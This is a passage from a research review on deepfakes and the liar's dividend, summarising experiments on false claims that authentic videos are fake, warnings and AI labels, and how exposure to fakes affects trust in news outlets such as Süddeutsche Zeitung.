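The denial lowered her belief by only 0.03, but an experiment comparing denial with silence would find a gap of 0.20 among people who reason perfectly, mostly because silence makes the politician look guilty. Silence has this effect only if participants notice it, and people reading about a scandal in a survey may not. Researchers could check by using two comparison groups, one that reads only about the scandal and another that also reads that the politician declined to comment.

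### A large effect against video in Germany

Grohmann and colleagues thought it premature to conclude that video resists false denials. Participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. So in early 2024 the researchers showed 182 participants in Germany, most of them students, clips of two American state politicians whom few of them would know. The politicians were Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both slurred their words in the clips, and participants had to imagine seeing one on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk.

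Half of the participants then read an invented apology and half read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability and whether the clip was manipulated, both from 1 to 7:

| Politician | Response | Leadership | Manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comey | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Comey | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Phelan | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
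| Phelan | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |

The leadership gap averaged about 1.2 points, or roughly one standard deviation. That is ten times the gain in support over an apology in Study 3, although the two experiments measured different things. Apologizing for being drunk at work also means admitting to something that bears directly on whether someone is fit to lead.

On the manipulation scale, 4 meant "undecided". The two politicians' average ratings rose by similar amounts, but from different starting points. Comey's went from leaning towards "not manipulated" to almost exactly undecided, which looks like induced uncertainty. Phelan's went from undecided to leaning towards "manipulated", which is closer to false belief.

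Phelan's average of 5.21 puts a limit on how many people were undecided. Nobody could answer above 7. If a share *q* of the group answered above 4, the average could be at most 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so:

*q* ≥ (5.21 − 4) ÷ 3 = 0.40

At least 40 percent of those who read Phelan's false claim must have leaned towards thinking that the authentic clip was manipulated. The same calculation for Comey gives only 4 percent, so almost everyone in that group could have been undecided or have leaned towards "not manipulated". Some of that 40 percent may have leaned only slightly, with a rating of 5, which is a weak false belief.

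These differences don't show how much suspicion the deepfake claims created, because nobody in the experiment saw a clip without a response. If viewers who read no response would have given Comey's clip a 3.7, then the false claim raised suspicion by about 0.4 points and the apology lowered it by about the same amount, so only half of the observed gap would be harm from the lie. Grohmann and colleagues suggest adding a group that reads no response.

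Their mediation analysis also attributes only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point leadership gap to participants' suspicion that the clip was manipulated. The other 1.01 points came from something else, such as the apology's admission of guilt. Even the 0.20 is uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned the responses but not the suspicion.

The experiment shows that a politician confronted with an embarrassing video can look much better by lying than by apologising, at least to strangers. Schiff and colleagues found that pleading uncertainty about a video helped no more than staying silent. Both findings would be true if people punished an apology and largely ignored the denial.

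### When someone else calls the video fake

A false label can also come from a third party. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch participants an authentic video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Union politician, speaking about EU climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check. One version alleged that the video contained inaccurate claims, and another alleged that it was a deepfake made by "the climate lobby". The comparison group read no fact-check. Everyone answered questions again three days later.

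Fact-checks alleging that the video was inaccurate or a deepfake both made it less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. Participants found the deepfake allegation less believable than the allegation of inaccuracy, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much. An accusation may therefore create doubt even in people who don't fully accept it. In a pretest with 108 people, credibility on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the allegation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake allegation.

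Support for the climate policy didn't change. People can doubt a speech without changing their minds about its subject, particularly if they formed their views long before hearing it. The speech's credibility fell most among participants who considered climate change urgent, perhaps because the others trusted it less to begin with.

Three of the five groups saw no fact-check in the first round, so their ratings should have differed only by chance, but two of them differed significantly from each other, which weakens the result. The deepfake allegation had a clear effect when compared with two of these groups but not with the third. The credibility rating also doesn't separate doubt about the footage from doubt about Timmermans.

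Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, asked about authenticity directly. They filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe, and made a deepfake version of the scene. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", which was false for those who saw the real footage. After watching, participants rated whether the video was a deepfake from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

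In April 2023, Americans who watched the real footage gave it an average score of 0.33 without a warning and 0.97 with the false warning. The share who thought the official was guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent. In September 2024, the researchers repeated the test in Britain with a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The false warning made little difference. The average score rose from −0.60 to −0.39, which could be chance, and the share who believed the confession because of the video fell only from 83 to 79 percent.

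The two experiments differed in country, story and actor, and each group had only 38 to 60 people, so they do not show that people had learned to resist false warnings by 2024. The second result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one of nearly half a standard deviation.

Clark and Lewandowsky used real and fake versions of the same scene, so they could compare a false warning with an accurate one. In the 2023 experiment, the average was 1.88 with the accurate warning on the deepfake, about twice the 0.97 with the false warning on the real footage. Without a warning, participants hadn't distinguished the two versions at all. The warning may have prompted people to look for flaws that only the deepfake had, but the difference in its effect on the two versions could be due to chance. Experiments on politicians' denials would benefit from the same design, which would show whether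 a denial affects discernment or only response bias.

All of these experiments took place before late 2025, when University of Colorado Boulder (2025) described how a reporter used the video generator Sora 2 to make fake police bodycam footage in less than a minute. The finding that false denials usually fail against video is the most likely to be out of date, because its data come from 2021 and 2022. Viewers who know how easy such footage is to make have more reason to take a denial seriously. If the liar's dividend has grown since then, some of the increase would therefore be warranted doubt, even though the politician is lying.

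### False denials in politics, war and court

Experiments show the effects that a false claim of fakery can have, but not how often people make one. In one real case, during the 2024 American presidential campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article, uses this episode to show that a supposed deepfake can make news even when no deepfake exists. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup. Hameleers and Marquart describe how supporters of Ukraine dismissed an authentic video of Vladimir Putin in March 2022 because of a glitch near his hand.

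These false claims don't always convince people. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said a leaked recording of him and two colleagues was AI-generated, although investigations found it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement on X. About 91 percent expressed distrust of him, 3 percent expressed uncertainty and 2 percent expressed belief. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices in the recording. That argument gets weaker as AI improves.

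The percentages describe popular comments, not Sudanese opinion. People who became unsure have less reason to post than people who are angry, and other users are less likely to "like" a hesitant comment. If 1,000 people read Ardol's statement and 300 were left wondering, the top comments might look the same as if no one had been.

In *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht list only a handful of attempts to dismiss real evidence as fake in court, all unsuccessful. One was in the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Another was in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, in which the company's lawyers suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. Jenkins and colleagues had seen no such claim in proceedings over mass atrocities before mid-2025.

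Jenkins and colleagues' project also ran a mock trial in September 2023 with a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. The jurors worried less about deepfakes than about whether the evidence was strong enough and whether they could trust the source of the video, whose creator wasn't there to testify. However, expert witnesses had vouched for the footage, which won't happen in many trials.

More recent accounts are mixed. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that American defence lawyers have begun using what it calls "the deepfake defense". In June 2026, Starling Lab (2026) still described deepfakes in the courtroom as a theoretical threat, although its main concern was fabricated evidence rather than false denials.

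A failed denial can still help the person who makes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that audio of him giving an unlawful order was cloned. It argues that the claim can have "procedural value" even if the judges reject it. For example, prosecutors might have to spend months finding experts to authenticate the audio. A count of successful denials would leave out that benefit.

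### Why case counts mislead

The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that examines suspicious recordings. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes more than three years of this work in countries including Ghana, India, Mexico and the United States. WITNESS reported in May 2026 that in about a third of the cases the force analysed, someone had falsely labelled authentic media as AI-generated.

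This is a third of the cases that reached the force, not a third of all authentic recordings or of all accusations. The force exists to analyse what WITNESS calls "suspected AI content". According to Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* (2025), it connects forensic experts with journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders. People have no reason to send it recordings that nobody questions, or fakes that a journalist can expose without help.

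The share of cases that are authentic can therefore change even when the number of false accusations doesn't. Suppose the force receives 90 cases in a year, 60 of them fakes and 30 authentic recordings that someone has called fake. If the next year is the same except that journalists have learned to expose 30 of the fakes themselves, the force receives 60 cases, and authentic recordings make up half of them instead of a third.

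The count also combines deliberate lies, such as a politician seeking a liar's dividend by calling a real recording fake, with sincere mistakes, such as a viewer taking a shadow for a sixth finger. It can't measure how many people believed the labels, or how many witnesses kept a recording to themselves because they expected others to call it fake.

To estimate how common false denials are, researchers would have to start with authentic recordings instead of disputed ones. They could collect 200 damaging recordings that investigators later authenticated, whether or not anyone had disputed them, and check how the people in them responded. If 10 of those people had called the recording fake, the rate of false denial would be 5 percent, even if those 10 recordings made up a third of a forensic team's cases. Surveys at the time of each denial could measure how many people stopped believing the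 recording, and how many of those were unsure rather than convinced that it was fake.

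## Testing whether fakes lower trust in other content

*Generalized doubt* spreads from the item that caused it to unrelated content, whereas a politician who falsely calls a recording a deepfake attacks only that recording. To test for it, researchers show one group fakes and a comparison group similar authentic material, then show both groups the same unrelated item. If the fakes show a mayor taking a bribe, the unrelated item might be authentic footage of a flood abroad. If fewer people accept the flood footage as real after seeing the fakes, their doubt has spread. Asking about the mayor wouldn't show this, because the fakes also made a claim about him that could affect the answers.

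Researchers rarely ran such tests before 2025. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* lists eight studies in which deepfakes affected people's beliefs, but only two dealt with beliefs about authentic information. One was Vaccari and Chadwick's Obama experiment, which found a tiny indirect effect on trust in news on social media. In the other, deepfakes of public figures affected how people saw real information about the same figures, so the real information was still related to the fakes.

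### Why measures of trust disagree

After the exposure, researchers can ask participants whether particular true items are accurate or how much they trust a source, or record what they do. These measures can give different results, even for the same people.

When people are asked how much they trust "the news," each of them decides what that means. One may think of the evening bulletin and another of TikTok. Exposure to fakes could make more people think of TikTok, which would lower average trust even if nobody had changed their opinion of any outlet.

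Questions about named sources avoid this problem, and they can reveal changes that cancel out in a general question. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Trust in the media and trust in other institutions can also move in opposite directions. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines, but with more confidence in political institutions among moderates and conservatives. The researchers did not control who saw fake news, so people who already distrusted the media may have sought it out.

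Behaviour, such as visiting a news site or cancelling a subscription, takes time or money, so it is less likely than a survey answer to reflect what people think they ought to say. But it is harder to interpret. Someone may visit a newspaper's site because she trusts it, because she wants to check a rumour, or because a war has started. Behaviour also depends on the alternatives. In a survey, she rates the newspaper by itself, but when she decides what to read, she compares it with other sources. She could trust it less than last year and still read it more, if her trust in the others has fallen further.

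### Feeds with more false news

Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, tested whether seeing a high proportion of false news makes people doubt the news in general. In two online experiments, 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. The researchers varied the share of false headlines between participants, from 17 to 83 percent. Participants gave 49,158 ratings, or about 18 each, so each person saw between about 3 and 15 false headlines.

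People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. They were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

The evidence on whether participants also doubted true headlines is less clear. According to the published paper, the share of false news did not affect how accurate participants thought the headlines were. But in an earlier version with the same main title, Altay and colleagues (2023) had reported that more false news made people more likely to rate true news as false. Both versions describe 2,735 participants. The fall in trust appears in both, so it is the more reliable result. Increased doubt about true headlines would have been better evidence of generalized doubt, but it is not among the published conclusions.

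The published results suggest that participants lowered their trust in the news but judged the headlines much as before, so their doubt also seems misplaced. Someone who notices that 15 of 18 headlines are false should become readier to reject the headlines in that feed. With a discernment score (d′) of 1.05, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best response bias rises from about −1.5 (accepting most headlines) when 3 of 18 are false to about 1.5 (rejecting most) when 15 are. But the researchers had chosen the mix, so it was no evidence about news outside the experiment.

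The false headlines did not have to be AI-generated for trust to fall. The experiment suggests that trust will fall if AI increases the share of false news people see, but it doesn't show whether people react more strongly to a fake video than to a false headline.

### When people take authentic images for AI

Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, came closer to a direct test with AI video. One group watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos doubted the authenticity of the later ones more, were less confident in their judgements and reported feeling less socially connected.

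With 100 participants, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, more than half a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Because the second set contained no AI videos, the results can't show whether the first group had become suspicious of everything or would also have caught more fakes. Some of the doubt was reasonable, since someone who has just watched a series of AI videos in a study has grounds to expect more.

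Many people suspect authentic images even when nobody has just shown them a fake. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images drawn from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half were AI-generated, but participants labelled 58.83 percent as AI-generated. If *a* is the share of authentic images that they called AI and *s* is the share of AI images that they called AI, then, with equal numbers of each:

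(*a* + *s*) ÷ 2 = 0.588, so *a* + *s* = 1.177

The error rate is *a* for authentic images and 1 − *s* for AI images, a difference of *a* + *s* − 1. Participants therefore misjudged authentic images about 18 percentage points more often than AI ones. Tan and colleagues found almost no such difference with pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. People may be more suspicious of political images, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. Neither experiment shows what made people suspicious, because neither varied how many fakes participants had seen beforehand.

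In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether doubt about a picture spreads to the outlet that published it. They gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, published by The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Participants chose whether to receive the site's newsletter, then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

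| Image, without credit or label | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentic photograph | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| AI image | 45.8% | 37.0% |

Participants could not tell the photograph from the AI image. The 47.2 percent who called the photograph AI had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, and the figure overstates how many firmly believed it. The type of image had no detectable effect on demand for the newsletter, although the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

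But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief caused this difference. That may be right, but they could randomly assign only the image, not the belief, so people with a low opinion of the site may have been more likely to think its photograph was AI-generated.

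The researchers tried to get around this by using the random assignment of labels. Labeling the AI image made more people believe that it was AI-generated, and the people persuaded by the label seemed to rate the outlet lower. The estimate for newsletter sign-ups was too imprecise to be useful. This method works only if the label affects opinions of the outlet solely through beliefs about the image, but one participant saw the label and assumed that AI had written the whole article.

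### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and well-respected German newspaper. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in February and March 2025 and describe it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

Readers who followed a link in an email or a pop-up window took one of two quizzes, chosen at random. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones were AI-generated. The comparison quiz showed only real pictures, including the originals the researchers had used to make the AI versions, and asked which countries they came from. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 94 percent were subscribers. On average, participants got 28 percent of the AI questions right, compared with 88 percent of the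 geography questions.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, by amounts too large to be chance:

| Outlet | Average trust after the comparison quiz (maximum 3) | Change caused by the AI quiz | Change as a share of that average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
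| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

The fall for Süddeutsche Zeitung equals about one reader in 53 moving down one level on the scale. The sources that readers already distrusted lost much more in proportion to their starting scores. Readers' scores for X and TikTok started so close to the bottom of the scale that they couldn't have fallen far in points.

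The overall fall in trust is 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract of the 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues, but 0.05 in their 2026 slides. Both figures may describe the same change. Trust in individual outlets fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 of each outlet's own standard deviation. The average of all six ratings fell by 0.037 points, but people differ less in that average than in their ratings of any one outlet. Its standard deviation is 0.397, so the fall is 0.09 standard deviations. Evaluators who compare effects in standard deviations should check which standard deviation each study used.

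The researchers linked about 6,000 of the participants to their activity on the newspaper's site. In the three days after the quiz, the people who had taken the AI version made about 2.5 percent more daily visits than the comparison group. The increase came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. The estimated gain fell from 0.085 visits a day in the first five days to 0.033 by days 16 to 20, and after the first five days it could have been due to chance.

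The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscription, or about a third less likely to have cancelled. With roughly 3,000 subscribers in each group, the difference is about 35 people. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

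Readers' stated willingness to pay for news did not detectably change. The survey answers alone therefore suggested a small loss of trust and no commercial benefit, even though people went on to use the newspaper more.

The quizzes differed in difficulty as well as subject, so some of the effect might come from doing badly on a hard quiz. Campante and colleagues found no difference in behavior between people who found the geography quiz hard and those who found it easy, which is reassuring, though few people struggled with that quiz. The AI quiz also both showed readers fakes and proved to them that they couldn't spot fakes, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

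### Scarcity and the value of a trusted source

Campante had expected something like this result. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* reproduces an interview in which he reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". In the researchers' model, readers want accurate information, and each source gives them the truth plus some error. AI fakes increase the error at every source, but a good outlet can keep some of the fakes out.

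For example, suppose a reader combines a newspaper with a social media feed. The error of the newspaper has a variance of 4 and that of the feed has a variance of 9. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each source by 1 divided by its variance:

weight on the newspaper = (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 9) = 0.69

Now suppose that fakes add 10 to the variance of the feed:

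| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI fakes | 4 | 9 | 0.69 |
| The newspaper lets in as many fakes as the feed | 14 | 19 | 0.58 |
| The newspaper keeps most fakes out | 6 | 19 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the reader is right to trust the newspaper less, because it is less reliable than it used to be, and to rely on it more, because the feed has become so much worse. With these starting values, the newspaper gains weight only if its error grows by less than four ninths as much as the feed's. A newspaper that often published fakes would lose both trust and readers.

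Lower trust on a survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are retreating from the news. But nearly all the participants in the Munich newspaper experiment already subscribed to an outlet that they rated close to the top of the scale. People with no outlet they trust to turn to might respond to the same quiz by giving up on the news. The experiment can't show whether they would, because it included only 1,004 non-subscribers.

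The same researchers have registered a larger trial of about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). One group received an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article, and the third received no email. The third group would show whether simply getting an email from the newspaper brings readers back. The registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, with no question about trust, so the trial can't test whether trust and use diverge again.

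### Suspicion of AI in book reviews

Outside experiments, people sometimes express doubt unprompted. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave one to three stars to bestselling books in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Of these reviews, 38 (about 4.4 percent) expressed clear suspicion.

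| Category | Critical reviews | Share suspecting AI authorship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 37 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 5.4% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1.0% |

The 35.1 percent for books on generative AI amounts to only 13 reviews. Dibia collected the reviews that customers had found most helpful and deliberately included many one-star ones, so the figures describe the most visible criticism. The share of all readers who suspected AI is probably much lower.

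Some of the suspicion may have been correct. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book independently cited evidence such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers appeared to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia couldn't establish how many of the books AI had written, so we can't tell from the reviews how much of the doubt was warranted. Star ratings could also hide the doubt. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

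A book published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't contain text from it. Dibia uses this fact to explain why categories with many older books might attract less suspicion, but researchers could also use it to measure unwarranted doubt. If reviewers increasingly accused books from 2015 of being AI-generated, the accusations would almost certainly be false, whatever share of new books AI was writing. Researchers could likewise track how often people call old photographs and videos fake.

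### What trends can't show

Long-running surveys seem to offer a simpler test, because they measured trust both before and after convincing fakes became common. Adena and colleagues cite a finding by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that trust in news has been low and falling in many countries since 2015. Something other than convincing fakes must have started this decline, because deepfakes first attracted attention in late 2017, and tools that let anyone make a realistic picture from a written prompt came several years later.

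Fakes could still have made the decline in trust worse, but the trend alone can't show whether they did. Elections, wars, a pandemic and changes in how people get their news all happened over the same years, and we can't observe what trust in Britain would have been without generative AI. A stable trend would be just as hard to interpret, since fakes might have lowered trust while better reporting raised it.

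Researchers can learn a little by comparing a country that had a notorious deepfake with a similar one that didn't, but only if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both. When AI fakes reach every country at about the same time, researchers have no unexposed country to use for comparison.

### Duration and repetition

The experiments tested very short exposures. Altay and colleagues' participants rated about 18 headlines. Adena and colleagues' participants read one article and typically finished the survey in eight minutes. The AI quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung had three questions and took a little over four minutes, although the researchers tracked subscriptions for months afterwards.

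In February 2026 Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects. They detected no difference in concern about misinformation or in trust in any outlet. The survey would have detected an effect on concern as large as the original 0.31 standard deviations, so the result is evidence against one that large. But the survey was too small to detect a change in trust of 0.05 standard deviations, so the loss of trust could have disappeared or persisted in full.

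Small effects can add up to a large one if they last. Suppose that each week's exposure to fakes lowers trust by 0.05 standard deviations and that a fixed share of the accumulated loss remains a week later. The total loss eventually levels off at:

0.05 ÷ (1 − share remaining)

If half of the 0.05 loss from each exposure remains at the next one, the total loss levels off at 0.1 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice. If 90 percent remains, it levels off at 0.5, and someone who began with average trust would fall to about the 31st percentile. People might also react less to each exposure as they get used to fakes, which would make both totals smaller. An experiment that measures trust once, minutes after a single exposure, can estimate the 0.05 loss but not the share that remains. To estimate that share, researchers would have to question the same people again after a week and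 after a month. To learn whether the effect of each exposure changes, they would also have to repeat the exposure between those surveys.

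## Separating the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings about them

The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz couldn't separate the effect of seeing fakes from the effect of learning about them. Neither could Wolf and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers told participants which videos were AI-generated. Separating the two effects would show whether reducing most of the doubt requires fewer fakes or different warnings.

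### Four groups instead of two

To separate the two causes, researchers can vary them independently. Half of the participants, chosen at random, watch a fake, while the other half watch a similar authentic clip. Half of each group also reads a warning about deepfakes. Everyone then judges the same unrelated authentic items, such as footage of a flood. These invented results show the share of each group that accepts the flood footage as real:

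| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched an authentic clip | 80% | 70% |
| Watched a fake | 76% | 65% |

The warning lowers acceptance by 10 points among people who watched an authentic clip and by 11 among those who watched a fake. The fake lowers it by 4 or 5 points. A study that compared only people who saw an authentic clip without a warning (80 percent) with people who saw a fake with one (65 percent) would find a drop of 15 points, and readers might attribute all of it to the fake.

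The difference between the warning's two effects, here 1 point, is called the *interaction*. A large interaction would mean that fakes and warnings do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. With 500 people per group, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the interaction, compared with about 4 for the warning's average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many people.

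Researchers should also ask participants at the end whether they suspected the first clip. A fake that nobody suspects gives viewers no reason to doubt anything else. If 30 percent of viewers suspected it and their acceptance of the flood footage fell by 13 points, the group's average would fall by about 4 points. The same fake could cause more doubt among people who are better at spotting fakes.

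### Warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, varied both whether participants saw a warning and whether the video was real or fake, but had them judge that same video instead of an unrelated one. In the first of their two experiments, both from 2020, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake version. In each half, some people also read a general warning above the clip that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

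Participants then rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video, or 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. The warning therefore made people more suspicious of both versions, but it did not detectably help them tell the two apart, because the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

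The second experiment used real footage from 2002, in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so his position might have surprised them. The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

| Video | Warning | Not a deepfake | Midpoint | Deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
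| Deepfake of the actor | No | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real Romney footage | No | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real Romney footage | Yes | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

With the actor's deepfake, the warning increased both uncertainty and the share of people who called the video fake. With the real Romney footage, the share who chose the midpoint fell by about 5 points, and the share who called the video fake rose by about 10. On balance, the warning seems to have led people to believe the real footage was fake rather than made them more uncertain about it. It also lowered the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion, by 14.1 points.

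Some of this doubt was reasonable, because viewers may take a warning directly above a clip as a hint about that clip. A news report about deepfakes that they read a week earlier gives no such hint and might have a much smaller effect. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts.

A general warning had a different effect in Clark and Lewandowsky's 2023 experiment with the official who confesses to taking a bribe. Some participants read only "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" and a short definition. Among those who then watched the real footage, suspicion that it was a deepfake if anything fell, from 0.33 to −0.18 on the scale from −3 to +3. Yet their average rating of the official's guilt also fell, from 2.18 to 1.49. These figures are imprecise because each group had only 39 people, but they suggest that a warning can weaken belief in what a video shows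 even when people don't decide that the video is fake.

### Fact-checks, tips and news about misinformation

Efforts against misinformation in general can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for judging news, or coverage of misinformation. Each type came in a standard version and one that the researchers had redesigned in the hope of avoiding side effects. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. These are the differences from the control group among the 2,008 Americans, in points:

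| Posts | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checks that focus on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that focus on the claim (redesigned) | −0.37 | No detectable change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No detectable change |
| Tips for spotting bias (redesigned) | No detectable change | −0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
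| Coverage explaining that misinformation is not widespread (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The falls in belief in true statements range from 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. Reassuring people that misinformation is not widespread did not prevent the fall. Fact-checks that focused on the claim lowered belief in true statements by 0.16 points in Poland, although they seem harmless in this table. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a detectable effect on belief in either kind of statement.

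Hoes and colleagues found that discernment, measured as the gap between ratings of true and false claims, improved only with the two kinds of fact-check in the United States and got worse with standard coverage of misinformation in Poland. Most of the posts didn't affect trust in institutions such as journalists, scientists and the government, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the increased doubt.

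When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. Two posts may therefore do little lasting harm, but the experiment can't show what happens to people who see such posts every day. An *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, to the team's declared interests.

### Labels on AI-generated content

A label marks a particular item, so it should cause less general suspicion than a broad warning. But a label such as "AI-generated" indicates how the item was made, not whether its claim is true, and people may confuse the two.

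*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings of their accuracy and people's willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points. People therefore did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false", but the AI label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones, whether humans or ChatGPT had written them.

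In the second experiment, the label had no detectable effect on participants who read that AI had only improved the style of the text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they read no explanation at all. People seem to assume the most extreme kind of AI use unless told otherwise, so part of the loss of belief comes from the label's vagueness, and a clearer label could prevent that part of the loss.

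Those experiments tested text, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested images in April 2025, with 672 Americans and 682 people from the European Union. Each participant judged 24 social media posts. Half made true claims and half false, and half of each kind had AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels wrongly added to or omitted from a third of the posts.

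Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI images, which they judged correctly 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall discernment (d′) was slightly lower with labels, at 0.41 compared with 0.47. Half of the posts with AI images made true claims, so a label was no evidence about whether a claim was true, and participants had no good reason to believe the true claims less.

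The overall response bias didn't detectably change, because the extra doubt about some posts and the extra belief in others roughly cancelled out. An evaluator who averaged over all the posts would find only a small loss of discernment. To find the two side effects, she would have to score labelled and unlabelled posts separately.

The researchers found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote their captions to make them true. People may become less wary of AI images as more news outlets use them for illustration.

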